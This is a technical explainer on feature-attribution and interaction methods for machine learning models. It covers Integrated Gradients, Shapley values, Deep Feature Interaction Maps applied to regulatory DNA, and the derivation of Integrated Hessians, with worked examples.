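# Integrated Hessians and gradient-based attribution to pairs of features

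## Attributions, interactions and second derivatives

Feature attribution splits one prediction of a machine learning model into scores, one for each input feature. A feature can be a pixel, a word, or a column in a table, such as age or blood pressure. Interaction attribution also scores pairs of features, because part of a prediction may come from two features acting together, and individual scores can't show that part separately. For example, a sentiment model that correctly classifies "this movie was not bad" has to combine "not" with "bad", since "bad" on its own suggests a negative review.

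Gradient-based methods compute such scores from derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives, so they are easy to obtain. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) introduced the central method of this family, Integrated Hessians, which applies an older attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to its own output.

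### Integrated Gradients

The model is a function f that takes d numbers and returns one. For a classifier, f is usually the raw score of a single class. The input to explain is x, with features x₁ to x_d. The method also needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an all-zero word vector. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The method then splits f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between baseline and input.

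An obvious first score for a feature is the gradient, the slope of the output in that feature at x. It fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. With baseline 0 and input 2 the output has changed by 1, yet the slope at the input is 0, so the only feature in the model receives no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the slope along the whole straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the feature's change:

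IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

That agreement is no accident. IG scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property with the name completeness (game theorists call it efficiency). The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

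d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that completeness gives each score a concrete meaning, because a score of 0.3 is 0.3 of the output change. The proof of completeness does not require a straight line, so any smooth path from baseline to input yields a complete set of scores, though generally a different one. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that have equal values and that the model treats interchangeably.

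The proof needs the derivatives to exist along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but this condition is slightly too weak. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂), explained at (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0). The gradient exists nowhere on the line between these points, because x₁ = x₂ all along it. In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, computing one gradient at each.

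### Interaction as departure from additivity

Two features interact unless f can be written as a sum of two functions, one that leaves out the first feature and one that leaves out the second. *Function Trees* (2024) equivalently says that two features interact when the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. Features can interact without being multiplied together. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, note that x₁ and x₂ interact in max(0, x₁ + x₂), even though they enter as a sum, because the function can't be written as a function of x₁ alone plus a function of x₂ alone.

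Interaction in this sense is a property of the model, distinct from correlation in the data and from the process that generated the data. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) warns that when features are nearly collinear, even a highly accurate model can contain strong interactions that the true relationship lacks, because a joint effect of two correlated features can imitate a curved effect of one. An interaction score can therefore be correct for the model even when the true relationship has no such interaction.

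To put a number on the interaction at a particular prediction, compare four outputs. A feature is "on" when it has its input value and "off" when it has its baseline value. Then

discrete interaction = f(both on) − f(only i on) − f(only j on) + f(both off)

The interaction between features i and j is the effect of switching on i while j is on, minus the effect of switching on i while j is off. For an additive function, the two effects are equal and the difference is zero. The difference is positive when the pair adds more to the output than the sum of the features' separate effects, and negative when it adds less. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) measures interaction over a whole dataset by averaging the absolute value of this difference over many pairs of inputs and references.

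With more than two features, computing the interaction of a pair also requires choosing values for the other features, and the result can depend on that choice. For x₁x₂x₃ at the all-ones input with a zero baseline, the discrete interaction of x₁ and x₂ is 1 if x₃ is on and 0 if x₃ is off. The other d − 2 features have 2^(d−2) such settings, too many to try when d is large. Tsang and colleagues average the squared interaction over only two settings, one with all the other features on and one with them all off, and assume that mixed settings seldom matter.

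The second measure is the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, the rate at which the slope in xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of all second partial derivatives of f, with the mixed ones off the diagonal and the curvature in each single feature on the diagonal. For f = x₁x₂, the off-diagonal entries are 1 at every input and the diagonal entries are 0. In a smooth function, two features interact exactly when their mixed partial derivative is non-zero at some input.

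The discrete interaction adds up the mixed partial over a rectangle. Hold the other features fixed, write f(s, t) for the output with feature i at s and feature j at t, and let s run from x′ᵢ to xᵢ and t from x′ⱼ to xⱼ. Integrating over t first undoes one of the two derivatives and leaves a difference of slopes:

∫∫ ∂²f/∂s∂t dt ds = ∫ [∂f/∂s (s, xⱼ) − ∂f/∂s (s, x′ⱼ)] ds

Integrating over s undoes the other and leaves the four corners:

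f(xᵢ, xⱼ) − f(x′ᵢ, xⱼ) − f(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) + f(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)

That is the discrete interaction. *A divided difference identity for a class of multiple integrals* (2026) proves the identity for any number of variables, with an alternating sum over all the corners of a box. The corner values don't depend on the order of integration, and the identity holds on every rectangle, however small. So if the second derivatives are continuous, the two orders of differentiation also agree, and the Hessian is symmetric. *You could simplify calculus* (2009) gives a short rectangle argument of this kind.

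The discrete interaction equals the average mixed partial over the rectangle, times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Regions where the mixed partial has opposite signs can therefore cancel. For example, the function sin(2πx₁)·x₂ has a discrete interaction of zero between (0, 0) and (1, 1) because it is zero at all four corners, although its two features interact strongly inside the rectangle.

Marichal and Mathonet (2009), in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube*, instead average the mixed partial over the entire unit cube, with a weight that peaks in the middle of the two features' range. Their index describes the function as a whole rather than explaining a particular input. For x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃, it is 1/2, halfway between the two discrete values. A method modelled on IG takes derivatives only on the straight line from baseline to input, which is the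 diagonal of the rectangle when there are two features. Much of the disagreement between interaction methods comes from where they take the second derivative and how they weight it.

### Equal scores, opposite interactions

IG scores alone cannot reveal an interaction, because functions with different interactions can have the same scores. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the line from the baseline to the input. The average of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so x₁ scores 1/2, and by symmetry so does x₂. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 1 − x₂, or 1 − α on the line, so both scores are again 1/2. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first function is a logical AND, which needs both features to output 1, and the second is a logical OR, which needs only one. Their discrete interactions are 1 and −1. The plain average (x₁ + x₂)/2 has no interaction and also gives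 both features a score of 1/2.

| Function, explained at the all-ones input from a zero baseline | Output change | IG score of each feature | Discrete interaction of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1/3 | 0 with x₃ off, 1 with x₃ on |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The product, the three-way product and the last function, a hinge, serve as test cases for the methods below. The hinge is zero for the first three quarters of the line to the input and then rises with slope 1 in each feature, which gives the score of 1/4.

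All of these numbers depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the product x₁x₂ with the baseline moved to (1, 0). The IG scores become 0 and 1 because only x₂ now changes. The rectangle therefore has zero width, so the discrete interaction drops from 1 to 0.

### Shapley values and Expected Gradients

The main alternative to IG is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Starting with every feature off, the features are switched on one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it comes on, averaged over all possible orders. For x₁x₂, the feature that comes on first adds 0 and the one that comes on second adds 1, so each averages 1/2. In general, with two features, the Shapley value is the effect of the feature on its own plus half of the discrete interaction. Shapley values also satisfy completeness,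 and they match IG on every function in the table, but the two can differ. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues find IG scores of 1 and 0, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, but Shapley values of 1/2 each. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. A more practical difference is that an exact Shapley value takes 2^d evaluations of the model, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Many of those evaluations are at mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. IG is itself the Aumann-Shapley value, an older rule from economics for sharing costs among continuously varying demands.

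IG has a weak spot in its single baseline. A feature whose value equals the baseline value scores zero whatever its role, so with a black baseline no black pixel can ever matter. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the single baseline by draws from the training data and average the resulting IG scores. They call the result Expected Gradients:

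EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

The expectation is over baselines x′ drawn from the data and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One estimates it by averaging over many draws of a baseline and an α, computing one gradient per draw. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. If (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely baselines for the product, the scores at (1, 1) are 1/4 and 3/4, the averages of (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). In a benchmark by Erion and colleagues on synthetic data with correlated features, Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 metrics, mostly by small margins (3.731 against 3.667 on the first). A stronger argument for Expected Gradients than these gains is that it avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.

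### Three questions for an interaction method

A pair's interaction score can have the opposite sign from its joint effect. Suppose that "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 1 and that together they lower it by 1.5. Their joint effect is −1.5, but their discrete interaction is +0.5, because the second word lowers the score by only 0.5 when the first is already present. Tsang and colleagues object to presenting the positive number as the pair's attribution. Janizek and colleagues reply that a group's total effect and its departure from additivity are different quantities, and that either may be of interest. They are right, but a reader who sees a positive score next to two negative words needs to know which quantity it is.

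Discrete interactions do not by themselves sum to the change in output. For x₁x₂x₃, the output changes by 1 when all three features go from 0 to 1, but the discrete interactions of the three pairs add up to 0 with the third feature off and to 3 with it on. A complete method, whose scores do sum to the output change, needs a rule for dividing up such higher-order effects. Janizek and colleagues argue that without completeness, the scale of an interaction score has no clear meaning.

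A ReLU network is built from units of the form max(0, u), so it is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The hinge is the smallest example. Its discrete interaction is 1/2, but its mixed partial derivative is zero at every point off the kink.

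## Deep Feature Interaction Maps: how one attribution changes when another feature is altered

One way to find interactions without second derivatives is to change one feature by a finite amount and see which attributions change. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) introduced a method based on this idea, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. They used it to study gene regulation, in which proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA and control the activity of genes. Each transcription factor recognises a short pattern of bases, its motif, and many bind in combination. A network that predicts binding from the DNA sequence may have learned these combinations, but attributions for single bases don't show them.

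### The procedure

The network receives the sequence as a table with one column per position and one row for each of the bases A, C, G and T. Each column has a 1 in the row of the base that is present and 0 elsewhere. To score interactions with one position, the source:

1. Compute the attribution Cₜ(x) of every position t in the original sequence x.
2. Replace the base at the source position s with a different base γ and leave the rest of the sequence alone.
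3. Compute all the attributions again.
4. For each target position t, subtract the new attribution from the old one.

The result is the feature interaction score:

FIS(t | s→γ) = Cₜ(x) − Cₜ(x with s changed to γ)

A positive score means that the target's attribution drops when the source loses its original base. Greenside and colleagues keep the largest of the scores for the three possible replacements. The interaction map is the table of these maxima for all sources and targets.

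The method also works on whole motifs. The target motif's score is the sum over all its positions. Trying every replacement for a source motif would take too long, so Greenside and colleagues overwrite each of its positions with the background frequencies of the four bases. This is faster, but it gives the network a blend of bases that no real DNA sequence contains.

A single backward pass gives the attributions of all positions at once. The method therefore needs one pass for the original sequence and one for each mutation, or F + 1 passes for F motifs. Mutating each base in a sequence of 1,000 to each of its three alternatives takes 3,001 passes. Mutating every pair of positions jointly would take about 4.5 million evaluations, since there are 499,500 pairs with nine combinations of replacements each.

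These counts are for an attribution method that needs only one pass. Greenside and colleagues used two fast methods, gradient times input and DeepLIFT. Gradient times input multiplies the slope at the input by the input's value. DeepLIFT compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity on a reference sequence and propagates the differences back to the input. The procedure also works with IG, but IG multiplies the number of passes by the number of points on its path.

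To test significance, Greenside and colleagues shuffle the sequences while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring bases occurs. They compute the same scores on the shuffled sequences and fit a normal distribution to those scores. A score from an original sequence counts as significant if its p-value under that distribution is below 0.05 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the large number of tests.

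### A finite difference of slopes

With gradient times input, the target's own value xₜ is the same before and after the mutation, so the score is

xₜ × [∂f/∂xₜ (x) − ∂f/∂xₜ (x with s changed)]

This is a finite difference of a first derivative. If the source is numeric and changes by a small amount h, dividing the bracket by h approximates the mixed partial derivative. For a larger change in the source, if the function is smooth, the bracket is the integral of the mixed partial over that change. Turning a mixed partial into a discrete interaction also requires integrating over the target's values. The method multiplies by xₜ instead, which treats the slope as constant between zero and xₜ.

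A finite difference can also find interactions in a ReLU network, where second derivatives are zero, because a large enough change moves the input across a kink. For example, suppose the function is the hinge max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), the input is (1, 1) and x₁ is the source. The sum inside is 0.5, so the slope in x₂ is 1 and its gradient-times-input attribution is 1 × 1 = 1. With x₁ switched to 0, the sum inside is −0.5, so the slope and the attribution are both 0. The interaction score on x₂ is therefore 1, although the output is only 0.5. The score is larger than the output because gradient times input applies the slope at x₂ = 1 to the whole change from 0 to 1, while the function is flat for the first half of that change.

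The score also depends on the size of the change. If x₁ moves from 1 to 0.9, the input stays on the same side of the kink and the score is 0, as is the Hessian's. The score is 0 for every new value of x₁ above 0.5 and 1 for every new value below 0.5.

*A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* (Ullah and Ben-Hur, 2021) computed the score with IG. On the hinge, IG gives x₂ a score of 0.25 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 1), where the line from the baseline never reaches the kink. The interaction score is the difference, 0.25, and by symmetry it is the same with x₂ as the source. The two scores add up to the discrete interaction of 0.5.

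This holds for every function of two features to which completeness applies, provided the source is switched to its baseline value. A feature at its baseline has an IG score of zero, so at (0, x₂) the other feature receives the whole change f(0, x₂) − f(0, 0). The score on x₂ is then IG₂(x) − f(0, x₂) + f(0, 0), and the score on x₁ is IG₁(x) − f(x₁, 0) + f(0, 0). By completeness the two IG terms sum to f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, 0), so the total is

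f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, 0) − f(0, x₂) + f(0, 0)

However, the interaction score can depend on which feature is switched off. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output to x₁. Switching off x₁ leaves the attribution of x₂ at 0, so the interaction score is 0. Switching off x₂ lowers the attribution of x₁ from 1 to 0, so the interaction score is 1. A user who checks only one direction could miss the interaction.

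| Function, at the all-ones input, source switched to 0 | Score in each direction, gradient times input | Score in each direction, IG | Sum of both directions, IG | Discrete interaction of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 with x₃ on |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With three features, the scores no longer match the discrete interaction. Switching off x₁ in the three-way product takes 1/3 from x₂ and 1/3 from x₃, so the pair x₁ and x₂ shows only 2/3 of its discrete interaction. The method also fails completeness, because the six ordered IG-based scores of the three-way product sum to 2 while the output changes by 1. Greenside and colleagues call their score "essentially an efficient approximation" of interaction scores based on Shapley values. On these examples, the quality of the approximation depends heavily on the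 underlying attribution method. Greenside and colleagues warn that this method's weaknesses carry over to the interaction scores, and they recommend checking results with more than one attribution method.

Choosing the replacement value is also difficult. Janizek and colleagues state that DFIM works only when features have a small number of discrete values, whereas the developers' code page, kundajelab's *DFIM*, describes it as applicable to any network and any type of input. As the hinge calculation shows, the arithmetic doesn't require discrete features. But a DNA base has only three alternatives, so one can try them all, while a continuous feature such as blood pressure has no obvious replacement value, and the score can jump from 0 to 1 depending on the choice. Using IG for the attributions reduces the problem, because its path already crosses the kink. Moving x₁ from 1 to 0.9 then changes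 the IG score of x₂ by about 0.04 rather than 0. Integrated Hessians goes further by replacing the single switch with a second round of IG.

### Experiments on DNA

Greenside and colleagues first tested the method on a simulation with a known answer. They generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 bases and planted motifs for two transcription factors, ELF1 and SIX5. A third of the sequences received only the ELF1 motif, a third only the SIX5 motif, and a third both. Only sequences with both motifs counted as positive. They also scattered two irrelevant motifs, AP1 and TAL1, across all three sets. A small convolutional network classified held-out sequences perfectly, so it must have learned to combine ELF1 with SIX5. Only ELF1–SIX5 pairs received high interaction scores. The vast majority of these pairs were significant, and no others were. DeepLIFT and gradient times input gave the same result.

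The next experiment used real binding data for GATA1 and TAL1, two factors known to bind together in the precursors of red blood cells. The network predicted binding from 1,000-base sequences. It reached an area of 0.953 under the ROC curve but only 0.459 under the precision-recall curve, which is harder to score well on when positives are rare. Greenside and colleagues used GATA1 motifs as sources and grouped the pairs by distance. The 13,004 pairs less than 20 bases apart had significantly higher scores than pairs in any of the three more distant groups (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Some strong interactions extended up to 70 bases. This agrees with a separate study of single-base variants in cells of the red blood cell lineage, which found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away.

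Greenside and colleagues tested DFIM on single bases using the yeast transcription factor Cbf1. An earlier laboratory experiment had measured Cbf1's binding to more than a million sequences, all with the same core motif, CACGTG, and five variable bases on either side. Greenside and colleagues took a network that predicted binding strength from the ten flanking bases and averaged the interaction maps over the 5,000 strongest binders. A T just before the core interacted strongly with an A just after it. The team that ran the experiment had already found this interaction by fitting a linear model with pairwise terms to the same network's predictions. Because both analyses examined the same network, their agreement is better evidence that DFIM describes the network accurately than that the interaction occurs in biology. The maps also showed an interaction between the same T and a T two positions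 after the core, which the earlier analysis had not identified. Among the 5,000 weakest binders, all interactions were weak.

Genetic variants provided the most independent check. A published catalogue listed single-base variants that change how strongly one of five transcription factors binds in human cells. Greenside and colleagues trained a network to predict which stretches of DNA are accessible in 18 cell types, without giving it any binding data. They then mutated each variant and recorded the largest absolute interaction score within 15 bases. For all five factors, the catalogued variants had significantly larger scores than control variants. In one example, JUND binds more strongly when the base is A than when it is G, and changing A to G eliminated the attributions of the whole JUND motif around it. Other variants eliminated the attributions of a weak motif's core even though they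 lay beside the motif. Greenside and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the many binding variants that lie outside strong motifs.

### Interactions that the data did not contain

The ELF1–SIX5 simulation did not test an important case, in which two motifs both affect the label but act independently. This is a harder control than the simulation's irrelevant motifs, which had no effect on the label and so gave the network no reason to use them. Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) ran the harder control in *Look at the Loss*, a workshop paper. Kundaje is also an author of the DFIM paper.

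They planted GATA1 and TAL1 motifs independently in random sequences of 100 bases and simulated binding counts. In the negative control, each strong motif added about 100 to the expected count, whether or not the other was present. In the positive control, one strong motif gave an expected count of about 60 and two gave about 170, which is 50 more than the sum of their separate counts. For each dataset they trained 45 networks, covering three architectures, three strengths of regularisation and five random starts. They computed the discrete interaction directly from the networks' predictions so that no attribution method could distort it.

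DFIM tests significance by comparing interactions with those in shuffled sequences. All 45 negative-control networks showed interactions significantly larger than this baseline. The largest false interactions occurred where both motifs had large individual effects. Shuffling destroys strong motifs and their large individual effects, so a score can exceed those from shuffled sequences merely because two strong motifs are present.

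Finkelstein and colleagues then checked whether the interactions helped prediction. They subtracted each interaction from the network's output and tested whether the error on held-out sequences rose. It rose in all 45 positive-control networks. Some negative-control networks used padding, which adds zeros to the ends of a sequence so that the network's filters can scan the edges fully. The false interaction significantly improved prediction in 19 of 45 networks with padding and 1 of 45 without it. In those 19 networks, the interaction seemed to compensate for errors in the motifs' individual effects, so even an improvement on held-out data doesn't prove that an interaction is real. A weaker test, which ignored the pairing of errors on the same sequence, classified every network correctly, but Finkelstein and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to other simulations. They advise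 checking that an interaction improves prediction across several architectures.

Part of the problem was the scale of the output. The networks predicted a transformed count, 2√(count + 3/8), rather than the count itself. Such transformations are standard in the field. Expected counts of 0, 100, 100 and 200 are additive, but their transformed values, about 1.2, 20.0, 20.0 and 28.3, have an interaction of −10.5. A network has to learn exactly this interaction for the counts to come out additive, and any error in it becomes a false interaction when the outputs are converted back to counts. Overfitting and poor convergence also contributed. In the negative control, networks with larger test errors tended to have larger interactions.

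The networks computed these interactions, so a faithful method should report them, even though the process that generated the data had none. The motifs were independent, so correlated inputs can't explain the mismatch, and better attributions would not have removed it. A claim about biology needs evidence beyond the interaction score, such as the measured binding variants in the 2018 paper.

### DFIM in current genomics

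Genomics researchers still use DFIM as a point of comparison, but faster methods have challenged it. Ullah and Ben-Hur infer interactions from a network's attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on every other. On three real datasets, their method found 12, 14 and 15 of DFIM's top 15 interactions and ran 8 to 20 times faster. *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) tested an improved version on simulated data with 40 to 80 interacting motif pairs. It was more accurate than DFIM and, on a deep network, over 100 times faster. On real data, DFIM was too slow to run on the deeper networks. The speed comparison is somewhat unfair to DFIM, since both papers used an implementation built on IG, which needs many gradients, while the original needs one pass. The attention-based methods also require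 a network with attention layers, while DFIM requires only an attribution method.

Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*. They describe DFIM as a hybrid of perturbation and attribution, and list it alongside joint mutation of two positions and Hessian-based methods. They warn that an apparent interaction from any of these methods may consist of additive effects lumped together, and point to newer statistical tests that try to separate additive effects from interactions.

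## Integrated Hessians: applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Hessians scores a pair of features using the model's second derivatives along the whole line from baseline to input. The whole line is necessary because a simpler method, which uses only the second derivatives at the input, fails on some very simple networks.

### The Hessian at the input

The mixed partial derivative at the input, an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, is the easiest interaction score to define because it needs neither a baseline nor a replacement value. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, use it to find interactions in trained networks. They start from the regression formula β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂, whose mixed partial equals the interaction coefficient β₁₂ at every input. In most functions the mixed partial varies between inputs,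 and each value describes the interaction only at its own input.

Cui and colleagues average the Hessian over the data to get one score per feature pair for the whole dataset. Averaging its absolute value misses few real interactions, but it also adds up noise, because a trained network's mixed partials are never exactly zero. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value cancels the noise, but it also cancels real interactions that are positive in one region and negative in another. As a compromise, they cluster the data, take the absolute value of the average within each cluster, and combine the results in proportion to cluster size. Their network is Bayesian, with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, so each score comes with an uncertainty.

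None of these averages helps when the second derivatives are zero at every data point. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that computes exclusive or (XOR) on two binary features. Its output is high when exactly one feature is on and low otherwise. The output is flat around all four possible inputs, so every entry of the Hessian is zero at those inputs, and so is any average over them. The plain gradient is a poor attribution for the same reason, since it is also zero where the output is flat.

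IG scores don't reveal the interaction either. Both features score 0 at (0, 0), which is the baseline. They also score 0 at (1, 1), because the output rises along the first part of the line from the baseline and falls back along the rest, so the slopes cancel. The scores therefore don't distinguish an input whose output is low because neither feature is on from one whose output is low because two features that would each raise it alone cancel each other.

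Integrated Hessians gives four zeros at (0, 0) and the following scores at (1, 1):

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.48 | −5.48 |
| Feature B | −5.48 | 5.48 |

The positive diagonal entries attribute an increase in the output to each feature. The negative off-diagonal entries show that the features undo each other's effect. Each row sums to the feature's IG score, which is 0, and the whole table sums to the change in output, which is also 0.

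### Deriving the formula

The IG score of feature i is a number for each input x, so it is itself a function of x. If that function is smooth enough, IG can explain it as it would explain any other model. Janizek and colleagues define the entry for features i and j as the IG score of feature j when the "model" is the IG score of feature i:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = IGⱼ applied to the function IGᵢ, evaluated at x

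The entry therefore measures how much feature j contributed to the importance of feature i. Written out with the definition of IG, it is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ (x′ + β(x − x′)) dβ

The variable β plays the same role in the second round as α does in the first, and both rounds use the same baseline.

Take two different features first. The derivative of IGᵢ with respect to xⱼ is

∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ (x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂/∂xⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

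The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ stays outside because it does not depend on xⱼ. The next step moves the derivative inside the integral. Leibniz's rule allows this if ∂f/∂xᵢ and ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ are continuous in the region of integration. When xⱼ moves by a small amount, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves by only α times that amount, so the chain rule contributes a factor of α:

∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ (x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

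The second round evaluates this derivative at x′ + β(x − x′) instead of x. That point is only a fraction β of the way from the baseline, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the point inside the integral becomes x′ + αβ(x − x′). Substituting both into the formula for Γᵢⱼ gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

On the diagonal, where j = i, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ does depend on the variable of differentiation. The product rule then produces an extra term:

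∂IGᵢ/∂xᵢ (x) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The same substitution as before gives the main-effect entry:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

Janizek and colleagues mistakenly write the second derivative in this last formula as ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the correct version, as do Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*.

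The first-order term matters most for features that act alone. For a linear model, all second derivatives are zero, so without this term the whole table would be zero even when the output changes.

Integrated Hessians has a stricter smoothness condition than IG, which needs only first derivatives along the line. Common activation functions such as the sigmoid, SoftPlus and GELU, which the language model DistilBERT uses, meet this condition. ReLU does not, so a ReLU network needs a smooth substitute for ReLU before the formula can be applied.

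### One integral instead of two

The double integral depends on α and β only through their product, so it reduces to a single integral. The reduction is a calculation made here and does not come from the papers cited. Let z = αβ. For a fixed β, z runs from 0 to β and dα = dz/β. Write h(z) for the mixed partial at the point x′ + z(x − x′). Then

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × h(αβ) dα dβ = ∫₀¹ ∫₀^β z × h(z) × (1/β) dz dβ

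Reversing the order of integration lets β run from z to 1 for each z. The integral of 1/β over that range is −ln z, which leaves

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (−z ln z) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + z(x − x′)) dz

The first-order term on the diagonal has no factor αβ, so its weight is −ln z:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (−ln z) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + z(x − x′)) dz + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹ (−z ln z) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x′ + z(x − x′)) dz

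Integrated Hessians is therefore a weighted average along the same straight line that IG uses. IG weights all points on the line equally, while Integrated Hessians uses the weight −ln z, which is large near the baseline and falls to zero at the input. Half of the weight lies in the first 19% of the line. This is because the second round uses the IG score of every input between the baseline and x, and each score depends only on the stretch of line leading up to that input. Almost all of these stretches include the points near the baseline, but few reach the points near x.

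The weight on the mixed partial, −z ln z, is zero at both ends of the path and peaks at z = 1/e, about 37% of the way along. It integrates to 1/4. Because the weight is zero at z = 1, the score is not influenced by the second derivative at the input itself, which is all that the input Hessian uses.

Because the method uses only the line, it can also miss an interaction elsewhere in the rectangle between baseline and input. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, where IG credits the whole output to x₁, all second derivatives are zero on the line beyond the baseline. Integrated Hessians therefore assigns the whole output of 1 to Γ₁₁ and gives an interaction of zero, although the discrete interaction is 1.

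### Completeness

The proof that the scores add up applies the completeness of IG twice. Since IGᵢ is zero at the baseline, completeness applied to the function IGᵢ gives the sum of row i:

Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(x′) = IGᵢ(x)

Summing over the rows and applying completeness to f gives the total:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The single-integral form confirms the first result independently. Let u(z) be the slope of f in xᵢ at the point a fraction z along the line. By the chain rule, u changes at the rate

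u′(z) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + z(x − x′))

Adding up row i of the table therefore gives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (−ln z) × [u(z) + z × u′(z)] dz

The bracket is the derivative of z × u(z). Integration by parts turns −ln z into 1/z and the boundary terms vanish, leaving (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ u(z) dz, which is the IG score of feature i. The u(z) in the bracket comes from the first-order term on the diagonal, and without it the rows would not sum to the IG scores.

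Rearranging the row sum gives a meaning to the diagonal:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = IGᵢ(x) − Σ_{j≠i} Γᵢⱼ(x)

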